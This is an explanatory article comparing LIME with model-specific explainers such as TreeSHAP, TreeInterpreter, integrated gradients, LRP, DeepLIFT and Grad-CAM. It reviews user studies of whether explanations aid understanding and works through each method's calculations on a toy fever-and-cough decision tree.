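# LIME and model-specific explainers compared by what users understand

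## What is being compared, and what counts as understanding?

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains single outputs of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, or program that sorts inputs into classes. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, without using the model's internals. Other techniques do use the internals, and each works on only one type of model. TreeSHAP follows the branches of decision trees, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM work backwards through the layers of a neural network. Developers offer all of these as aids to understanding. Few researchers have directly tested whether people understand a model better after LIME or after a technique that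 uses the internals, by showing people both kinds of explanation for the same model and giving them the same task.

### One rejected loan, two lists of reasons

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a classifier made of several hundred decision trees, and the classifier rejects an applicant. In the United States, the bank must send her a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the text and the purpose of the rules require those reasons to match the real basis of the model's decision. India's central bank also requires lenders to give their main reasons in writing, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the awkward position of a bank with this kind of model. A tree ensemble has no coefficients to quote, so the bank needs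 another way to find the reasons.

The bank's data scientist runs two explainers and has to choose which one's list to put in the letter. LIME ranks home ownership first, while TreeSHAP ranks the loan's risk grade first and home ownership outside the top ten.

The applicant is invented, but this kind of mismatch is common. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, home ownership was LIME's top feature overall but ranked eleventh under SHAP, the family of methods that includes TreeSHAP. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, so they differed more in order than in membership. The overlap can be lower for single predictions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran LIME, TreeSHAP and another tree-reading tool, TreeInterpreter, on a working fraud-detection model and kept each explainer's six highest-ranked features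 for each transaction. Over the whole experiment, LIME's lists included only 34 of the 111 available features, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. Explainers that read a model's internals can also disagree with each other, as TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter had only 53.0% of their listed features in common.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often met explainers that gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. This person would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second, even though the model was the same and only the explainer had changed. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations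 and asked how they would choose, 86% of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing.

The two lists can differ without either being wrong, because they don't measure quite the same quantity. LIME's numbers are the coefficients of a fitted formula, and SHAP's are shares of a predicted probability. The difference also doesn't show which list would give the applicant, a loan officer or an auditor a better idea of how the classifier behaves. To find that out, researchers have to ask people to read the lists and then answer questions about the classifier.

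### Local explanations and where they come from

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan as their example of when someone needs one. They contrast local explanation with global interpretability, which means knowing the general patterns and suits a scientist or someone checking a model for bias.

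Most local explanations in this field are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the loan, the features are columns in a table, such as income or past defaults. For a text they are usually words, and for an image they are pixels or patches. A positive number beside "past default" means the default pushed the output towards rejection, and a negative number means it pushed the output towards approval. The size of the number depends on what the applicant is compared with, which varies between methods.

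A model-agnostic explainer needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Examples include LIME, KernelSHAP, Anchors (which produces if-then rules) and occlusion (which blanks out part of an input to see how the output changes). Ribeiro and colleagues wanted this generality so that one tool could explain future classifiers and help practitioners compare very different models.

A model-specific explainer uses the internals of one class of model. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter work on tree ensembles, while LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients work on neural networks. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, the type common in image recognition. SHAP methods can be model-specific or model-agnostic. KernelSHAP is model-agnostic, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) counts TreeSHAP among the model-specific ways of computing SHAP values.

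### Two things called "model-specific"

The term "model-specific" has a second use. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, applies it both to tools that work only on neural networks and to reading the weights of a linear regression, because any reading of an intrinsically interpretable model is specific to that model. This use is reasonably consistent, but in a comparison with LIME it groups explainers with interpretable models. *Methods Overview*, from the current edition of the same book, separates models that are interpretable by design from post hoc methods, which people apply after training, and divides only the post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Cynthia Rudin drew a similar line in 2019 between a model whose structure a person can read and a black box that a second model explains afterwards.

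The readable kind is more clearly called a self-explaining model, meaning one whose own computation serves as the explanation. Examples are small decision trees, additive models (which add up a separate contribution from each feature) and prototype networks (which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples).

In the bank example, LIME and TreeSHAP can both explain the same rejection by the same several hundred trees. If loan officers predict the classifier's decisions better after studying TreeSHAP's lists than after studying LIME's, and the experiment was otherwise fair, the explainer caused the improvement. If the bank instead replaces the ensemble with a ten-line scorecard and the officers predict its decisions better, the cause is less clear. The scorecard may be easier to predict with or without an explanation, and it may also reject different people.

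Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both kinds of explainer in one study. LIME and Anchors explained an existing neural network, while the prototype method was itself a neural network that produced its own explanations. If the prototype method beat LIME, the result would therefore reflect the model and its explanations together. That comparison might reasonably interest a bank that is free to choose its model, but it wouldn't help one that has to explain a system already in use. Jesus and colleagues faced the second situation. They weren't allowed to change the fraud model, so they tested only post hoc explainers.

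Few studies hold the model fixed and include LIME alongside model-specific explainers, and some of those measure something else. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, come closest to the direct test. They compared LIME, six explainers that depend on a neural network's internals and two random baselines on one kind of text classifier. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, showed 455 people heatmaps from LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM, but they were studying the heatmaps' colours. They used several explainers only so that a colour effect wouldn't depend on one of them.

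### What a person who understands the model can do

Speith's framework, as Labarta and colleagues describe it, lists six abilities that "understanding" could cover: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. An experimenter comparing explainers needs abilities with checkable answers, so understanding here means that a person can predict the model's output, say what would change it, or find the model's faults.

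Prediction is the test of understanding that researchers have worked out most carefully. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they take success as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output for it. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. If a loan classifier would approve a borrower who won't repay, the correct prediction is "approve".

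In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original test, people saw an input with its explanation and predicted the model's output for that same input. Many explainers make this task trivial. A LIME display, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore let people study 16 examples with explanations and then tested them on other inputs without explanations. At the bank, a loan officer would study 16 explained applications and then predict what the classifier will do with a seventeenth.

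In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, after seeing an explanation of a rejected loan application, the person might predict whether the classifier would still reject the applicant if she asked for half the money. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a harder task, in which the person works out what change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal used ready-made changes instead because people's own edits are difficult to collect at scale.

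A user can know which features counted without knowing what would change the output. Using home-equity credit data, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) took up to four top-scoring features from each explanation and checked whether the applicant could get a different decision by acting on any of them. In 92.7% of LIME's explanations and 77.3% of SHAP's, there was no such feature. Those lists may still have been accurate about what weighed on the decision, since a feature like length of credit history can matter even though the applicant can't quickly change it. The check is also stricter than counterfactual simulation, where the experimenter may change things that the applicant can't. Still, someone who receives "principal reasons" will probably read them as advice.

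LIME was originally promoted as a way to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who notices this has learned something important that couldn't be seen from the accuracy figure. The same reader might still be bad at predicting the classifier's output for the next post, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

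### Liking, trusting and deciding

Many user studies of explanations measure none of this. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 of these studies and grouped their measures into trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of people and AI. They also separated studies where people report their own understanding from studies where people are tested on it. Explanations had positive effects on reported understanding and mixed effects on test results.

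That gap is a good reason to distrust satisfaction ratings. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate the quality of explanations and found no sign that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped with counterfactual simulation. In the heatmap experiment by Labarta and colleagues, participants averaged 73% confidence and about 51% accuracy.

Trust is also different from understanding. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Better understanding can lower both kinds of trust, and sometimes it should. Anybody who understood the newsgroup classifier would trust it less, so if an experiment scored explainers by how much trust they produced, LIME would score lower for helping users understand that classifier.

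Faithfulness does not depend on whether a reader understands the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. A printout of all several hundred trees would be perfectly faithful, but no applicant would learn much from it. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

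### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed score, without human participants, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For example, a researcher can delete the words that an explainer marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence in its predicted class falls. If confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the explainer scores 0.60. Such tests are cheap to run and dominate the field. Rong and colleagues cite a review in which only about 20% of evaluations involved human subjects. Some researchers now have language models do the simulation tasks in place of people, a trend that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of scaling up human studies. This is still functionally-grounded evaluation because no people take part,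 even if the task resembles one designed for them.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They are usually lay people, who are easier to recruit than experts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained two networks to classify Amazon reviews, stopping one early to make it worse. They showed people a review that both networks had put in the same class, with the words an explainer had picked out for each network, and asked which network seemed more reasonable. The explainer gained one point for a confident correct choice and half a point for a hesitant one, and lost the same amounts for wrong choices.

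Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing the real task. Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review real transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone and 51.0% of the time when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy to between 56.5% and 59.7%, and the differences in accuracy between LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter were not statistically significant. The experiment is about as realistic as such studies get, and it compares LIME with model-specific explainers on one model. But the researchers recorded decisions, speed and opinions, and did not ask the analysts to predict the model's output. All the transactions came from the range in which the model was least certain, so even an analyst who understood the model perfectly might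 have made the best decisions by ignoring it.

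## How do LIME and model-specific explainers compute their answers?

LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter can list different features for the same fraud alert because they calculate their answers differently. The calculations are easier to follow on a very small model, such as the decision tree for scoring disease risk in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). The tree checks for fever and then for cough, and outputs 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is (80 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 20.

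The patient in this example has both symptoms and scores 80. Each explainer assigns one number to fever and one to cough. Depending on the explainer and its settings, these numbers can be 20 and 40, 30 and 30, 40 and 40, or 80 and 80, even though the two symptoms have identical roles in the score.

### LIME, step by step

LIME first rewrites the input as a row of ones and zeros that a person can read. For a text, each position records whether a particular word is present, even if the classifier uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. For an image, each position stands for a super-pixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels, and a zero means that LIME greys out the patch. This step limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a behaviour that the presence or absence of patches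 cannot explain. The patient becomes (1, 1), where a zero would mean that the symptom is absent.

Next, LIME makes altered copies. For each copy, it randomly picks how many of the 1s to keep and which, turns the result back into a real input, and runs the model on it. The patient has only four possible copies, and the tree outputs 80 for "both" and 0 for "fever only", "cough only" and "neither". A review with 200 different words has 2²⁰⁰ possible copies, so the user sets a number of samples. Each sample requires running the model once. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one by Inception, Google's image classifier.

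LIME then weights each copy by its closeness to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy z and the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. A large σ gives all the copies nearly equal weight, while a small σ leaves only the closest with much influence.

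Finally, LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs and reports its coefficients as the explanation. The formula is a weighted sum, g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, where z′ is the copy's row of ones and zeros. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model. The first part penalises errors, especially on nearby copies. The second part, Ω, penalises complexity. It is zero if the formula uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those K by least squares.

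With two features, the fit needs no penalty. If all four copies have equal weight, the coefficient for fever is the average output with fever, (80 + 0)/2 = 40, minus the average without it, which is 0. The coefficient for cough is also 40. The intercept is the average output minus half of each coefficient, 20 − 20 − 20 = −20. This formula predicts 60 for the patient, 20 for either symptom alone and −20 for neither. Each prediction is off by 20 because no weighted sum can reproduce a score that is above zero only when both symptoms are present.

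If the weight on the "neither" copy falls towards zero, the formula has only three outputs left to match. It can match all three with −80 + 80 × fever + 80 × cough, which gives 80 for both symptoms and 0 for either one alone, so each symptom now gets 80. This formula would be badly wrong about a patient with neither symptom, but that error no longer affects the fit.

LIME's answer moves smoothly between these extremes as the kernel width changes. With straight-line distance, D² is 1 for a copy with one symptom and 2 for the copy with neither. If the four copies appear equally often, both coefficients equal 80/(1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²). For the same tree and patient, a kernel width σ of 2 gives 45, a width of 1 gives 58, and a width of 0.5 gives 79.

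The choice of K can matter just as much. With K = 1 and equal weights, LIME has to drop one of two interchangeable symptoms from the explanation, and the one it keeps gets 40.

The random seed also affects the answer, because it determines which copies LIME draws. Suppose LIME draws only eight, all with equal weight, and gets two with both symptoms, one with fever only, three with cough only and two with neither. The best fit is now 51 for fever and 29 for cough. Swapping the counts for "fever only" and "cough only" flips the ranking. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the proximity weights made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. The second view seems safer, since a narrow kernel leaves fewer samples with real influence on the fit. More samples reduce the noise, and 5,000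 is plenty for two symptoms. Fixing the seed makes the draw repeatable but doesn't reduce the noise.

Anchors also works from outside the model, but it returns a rule instead of numbers. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) describe these rules as local "sufficient" conditions, meaning that if an input meets them, the model will very probably give the same output whatever the other features are. For this patient, the rule has to be "fever and cough" rather than just "fever", because half of all patients with fever score 0. A patient without a fever gets a shorter rule, "no fever", since that alone guarantees a score of 0.

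### TreeInterpreter and the order of the splits

TreeInterpreter starts at the top of the tree with the average output over the training data and follows the patient's path downwards. At each split it credits the change in the average to the feature that the split uses:

contribution of feature i = Σ (average output after the split − average output before it)

For a single tree, TreeInterpreter computes the contribution of feature i by summing the changes in average output at the splits on that feature along the patient's path. For an ensemble, it adds up the contributions from all the trees. It has to read the path, the feature at each split and the average output at each node.

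The patient's path starts at the average score, 20. Patients with a fever average (80 + 0)/2 = 40, so fever contributes 40 − 20 = 20. Patients who also have a cough score 80, so cough contributes 80 − 40 = 40. The contributions add up to 60, the difference between the patient's score and the average.

Cough gets twice as much credit as fever only because the tree checks it second. A tree that checked cough first would give each patient the same score as this tree does, but TreeInterpreter would report 40 for fever and 20 for cough. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it can't distinguish the two trees.

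Lundberg and colleagues show that this can lower a feature's score when the model comes to depend on it more. They change the model so that a cough adds another 10 points whether or not the patient has a fever. Cough now matters more, so the new tree checks it first. The average output is 25, patients with a cough average (90 + 10)/2 = 50, and the patient with both symptoms scores 90. TreeInterpreter therefore gives fever 90 − 50 = 40 and cough 50 − 25 = 25, down from 40 for cough in the original model.

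Large ensembles reduce the problem because different trees split on features in different orders. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proves that the problem disappears for yes-or-no features in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees. But real ensembles are finite, and training puts the most useful splits near the top of each tree, where TreeInterpreter tends to give too little credit.

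### TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP

TreeSHAP deals with the order problem by averaging over all possible orders. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Write v(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

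where M is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the patient, v is 20 with nothing known, 40 with only fever known, 40 with only cough known, and 80 with both. Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. Cough's value is the same. In the changed model with the extra 10 points for cough, fever's value stays at 30 and cough's rises to 35, as it should.

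A direct calculation needs v for every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. TreeSHAP avoids this by going through each tree once and tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP doesn't use sampling, so it needs no random seed.

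TreeSHAP reads every split, threshold and leaf value, plus the number of training cases that passed through each node. To estimate v, it follows the patient's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by their counts.

That estimate is less neutral than it looks. Suppose fever and cough usually occur together, so that 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. The average output is now 32. With only fever known, TreeSHAP enters the fever branch, where 80% of patients also have a cough, and gets 0.8 × 80 = 64. With only cough known, it can't resolve the fever split at the top, so it weights the two branches equally and gets 40. It makes no use of the fact that 80% of coughing patients have a fever. The results are:

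- fever: ½ × (64 − 32) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 36
- cough: ½ × (40 − 32) + ½ × (80 − 64) = 12

The symptoms are interchangeable in both the scoring rule and the data, yet fever gets three times as much credit because the tree checks it first. Lundberg and colleagues say their method gives credit impartially, regardless of a feature's depth in the tree, which is true in the original example but not in this one. Their software also has an option that treats features as independent and fills in unknown values from a set of reference patients. With all the patients in this example as the reference set, this option gives each symptom 24.

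*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that only Shapley values satisfy three properties at once: the contributions add up to the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model comes to depend on it more. The claim that SHAP is the uniquely right attribution is based on this proof. But the proof takes v as given, and the example with correlated symptoms shows how much the contributions can change with the choice of v.

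The same paper introduced KernelSHAP, which gets Shapley values from a regression like LIME's. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces LIME's proximity weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of ones in z′ and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both ends. For the patient, a zero now means "unknown" rather than "absent", so the formula has to start at 20 and reach 80. The best fit gives 30 to each symptom, as TreeSHAP does, using only the model's outputs. The drawback is sampling. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance explanations for a single kidney-disease dataset.

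### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which a model's output changes as each input changes. The software that trains neural networks already computes it, but trees have no useful gradients because their output is flat and then jumps. The network 80 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same outputs as the tree, where x₁ is fever and x₂ is cough, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network outputs 80 × 1 = 80 for both symptoms, 80 × 0 = 0 for one, and 80 × ReLU(−1) = 0 for neither.

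At the patient's input, a small increase in either number raises the output by 80 times as much, so the gradient is 80 for each symptom. Multiplying each gradient by its input also gives 80, and the two products add up to 160, twice the patient's score.

The gradient depends on the network's outputs between the four real cases. The network 160 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) also outputs 80, 0, 0 and 0, but its gradient at the patient's input is 160 for each symptom. Patients either have a symptom or don't, so patient data could never distinguish the two networks. LIME runs the model only on those four cases, so it would explain both networks identically.

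A gradient can also miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient is zero at an input of 2, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

They proposed integrated gradients as a solution. The user picks a reference input x′, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

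IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the patient, the reference input is (0, 0), which means no symptoms. The line consists of the points (α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. While α is below ½, x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and the gradient is 0. Above ½ the gradient is 80. The integral is ½ × 0 + ½ × 80 = 40, so each symptom gets (1 − 0) × 40 = 40. The total is 80, which is the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. The second network also gives each symptom 40, because its gradient is 160 over the last quarter of the line and 0 before that.

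The software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. It uses only gradients with respect to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues emphasise that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. But the attributions do depend on the reference input. If it is a patient with a fever and no cough, fever gets 0 because it doesn't change along the line, and cough gets the full 80.

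Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line was the only path that treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but proves that other sets of assumptions do single out the method. This affects the argument for preferring integrated gradients but not the calculation.

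### LRP and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. LRP starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Each neuron divides the relevance it holds among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

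Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron j, and Σₖ zₖⱼ is the total arriving at j. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevances in each layer should add up to the score that LRP started with, a property called conservation. LRP needs access to all the weights and activations in the network.

The stand-in network has one hidden neuron, which receives 1 from fever, 1 from cough and a constant −1, called the bias. The hidden neuron holds all 80 points of relevance. Dividing them between the two symptoms alone gives each ½ × 80 = 40. If the total in the denominator includes the bias, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so each symptom gets 80 and the bias gets −80. The second version matches gradient times input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating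 Activation Differences*, note that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

The division becomes unstable when the total arriving at a neuron is close to zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a number ε, usually small, to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the classification layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. With ε = 1 at the hidden neuron and no bias in the total, each symptom would get 80/3, or about 27, and the remaining third of the 80 would be lost. LRP is a family of rules, so a study that names only "LRP" hasn't fully specified what people saw.

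DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also works backwards through the layers, but it passes back differences from a reference input. Here the reference is a patient with no symptoms, for whom the hidden neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. For the actual patient it receives 1 and outputs 1. Its input has risen by 2 and its output by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a multiplier of ½. Each symptom gets 1 × ½ × 80 = 40. The method needs the activations for both inputs, and the user has to choose a sensible reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image for handwritten digits and either background letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA. In their comparison with LIME, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the ε-rule for LRP and a reference text whose word embeddings were all zeros for DeepLIFT.

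LRP and DeepLIFT depend on the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different attributions from these methods, which they consider a defect. It is a defect for someone who wants to know how the output relates to the input, though someone studying the network's internal computation might disagree.

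### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing where in the image the filter responded. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer because, they argue, its filters respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its maps still record where those things are.

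The calculation has two steps. First, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ and averages over the Z cells to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂Aᵏ

Then it adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and removes the negative values:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ )

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it takes much less computation than methods that cover up parts of the image one at a time. The heatmap is coarse, however. In VGG, a standard image network, the last convolutional maps measure 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretches the result to the size of the image. The ReLU also removes any region that counted against the class.

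The fever-and-cough network has no convolutional layer, but we can add one by treating the two symptoms as the two pixels of a tiny image, with a single filter that copies each pixel unchanged. The feature map is (1, 1) and the gradient at each cell is 80, so the average gradient is 80 and the heatmap is 80 at both pixels. These values add up to twice the score, so only the relative brightness of the pixels is meaningful here.

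### Why the numbers differ

The table shows what each explainer needs from the model and its results for the patient. The first four rows use the original tree, and the rest use the stand-in network.

| Explainer | What it needs from the model | Fever | Cough | The question behind the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (K = 2) | Outputs | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 | What are the slopes of the best simple formula near this patient? |
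| KernelSHAP | Outputs | 30 | 30 | How far does learning this symptom move the expected score, averaged over orders? |
| TreeInterpreter | The patient's path and the average at each node | 20 | 40 | How far did the average move at each split on the way down? |
| TreeSHAP | All splits, leaf values and case counts | 30 | 30 | The same as for KernelSHAP |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the input | 40 | 40 | How much of the gap from the reference input built up through this symptom? |
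| DeepLIFT | Weights, and activations for two inputs | 40 | 40 | How does the gap divide when each layer passes it back? |
| LRP (without ε) | Weights and activations | 40 or 80 | 40 or 80 | How does the score divide when each layer passes it back? |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional maps and their gradients | 80 | 80 | Where are the patterns that raise the score for this class? |

TreeSHAP gives each symptom 30 and integrated gradients gives each 40 because the two methods use different reference inputs. TreeSHAP starts from the average patient, who scores 20, and its numbers add up to 60. Integrated gradients starts from a patient with no symptoms, who scores 0, and its numbers add up to 80. If TreeSHAP uses the patient with no symptoms as its only reference, the first symptom adds nothing and the second adds 80, whichever comes first, so each symptom gets 40 when averaged over the two orders.

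Methods can still disagree when they use the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between those points. The Shapley value splits the rise equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

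The 80s from the gradient and from LIME with a narrow kernel measure sensitivity. The patient's score would fall from 80 to 0 if either her cough or her fever went away. Because the 80s aren't shares of a total, they can add up to more than her score. They are more useful for predicting the effect of one change, while the 30s are more useful for dividing up the 60-point difference between her score and the average.

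## What can a reader infer from each kind of explanation?

Suppose a doctor reads an explanation of the patient's score of 80 and wants to know what the score would be if the patient's cough cleared up. The tree would give a score of 0. The model is small enough that we can check whether each explainer's numbers lead to that answer without testing anyone. This check helps us interpret the experiments on people, because a reader can follow an explanation correctly and still get a wrong answer.

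### Three questions about one patient

The obvious way to predict the model's output without a symptom is to subtract that symptom's contribution from the current output. TreeSHAP gives the cough 30 points, so a doctor would predict 80 − 30 = 50 for a patient with a fever but no cough. TreeInterpreter gives it 40 points, so the doctor would predict 40. With LIME, the doctor can put the new symptoms into the fitted formula. The narrow-kernel formula, −80 + 80 × fever + 80 × cough, gives the correct answer of 0, while the wide-kernel formula gives 20.

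The ranking changes if both symptoms clear up. The true score is still 0, but the narrow LIME formula now gives −80. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter both give 20, the average patient's score. Integrated gradients, with a symptom-free patient as the reference input, gives 80 − 40 − 40 = 0.

The doctor might instead ask why this patient scores 60 points more than average. TreeSHAP's numbers add up to exactly those 60 points, and so do TreeInterpreter's. LIME's coefficients don't have to match that total, and they add up to anything from 80 to 160.

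| Explainer | Score without the cough | Score without either symptom | Sum of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| TreeInterpreter | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| LIME, narrow kernel | 0 | −80 | 160 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 20 | −20 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients, symptom-free reference | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 | 60 (gap from the average) |

The error from subtracting grows when more features have to occur together. Suppose a tree outputs 80 if a patient has all five of five symptoms and 0 otherwise, and each symptom is present independently in half of patients. The average score is 2.5, so TreeSHAP gives each symptom 77.5/5 = 15.5. Removing any one symptom would lower the score from 80 to 0, but a reader who subtracts 15.5 would predict 64.5. TreeInterpreter gives the symptom at the top of the tree only 2.5 points and the one at the bottom 40.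 This is an example of the bias against early splits that Lundberg and colleagues found in rules of this kind.

### Slopes and contributions

The narrow LIME fit gives slopes, which describe how the output changes when one feature changes and the rest of the input stays the same. TreeSHAP gives contributions, which are each feature's share of the difference between this output and the output for a reference input.

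Both model-agnostic and model-specific explainers can give slopes or contributions. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP give this patient the same contributions, although only TreeSHAP uses the tree's structure. A plain gradient is a slope, like the result of a narrow LIME fit, although computing it requires access to a neural network's internals. So if people predict changes better with LIME than with TreeSHAP, the reason may be that they saw slopes rather than contributions, and not that only TreeSHAP uses the model's internals.

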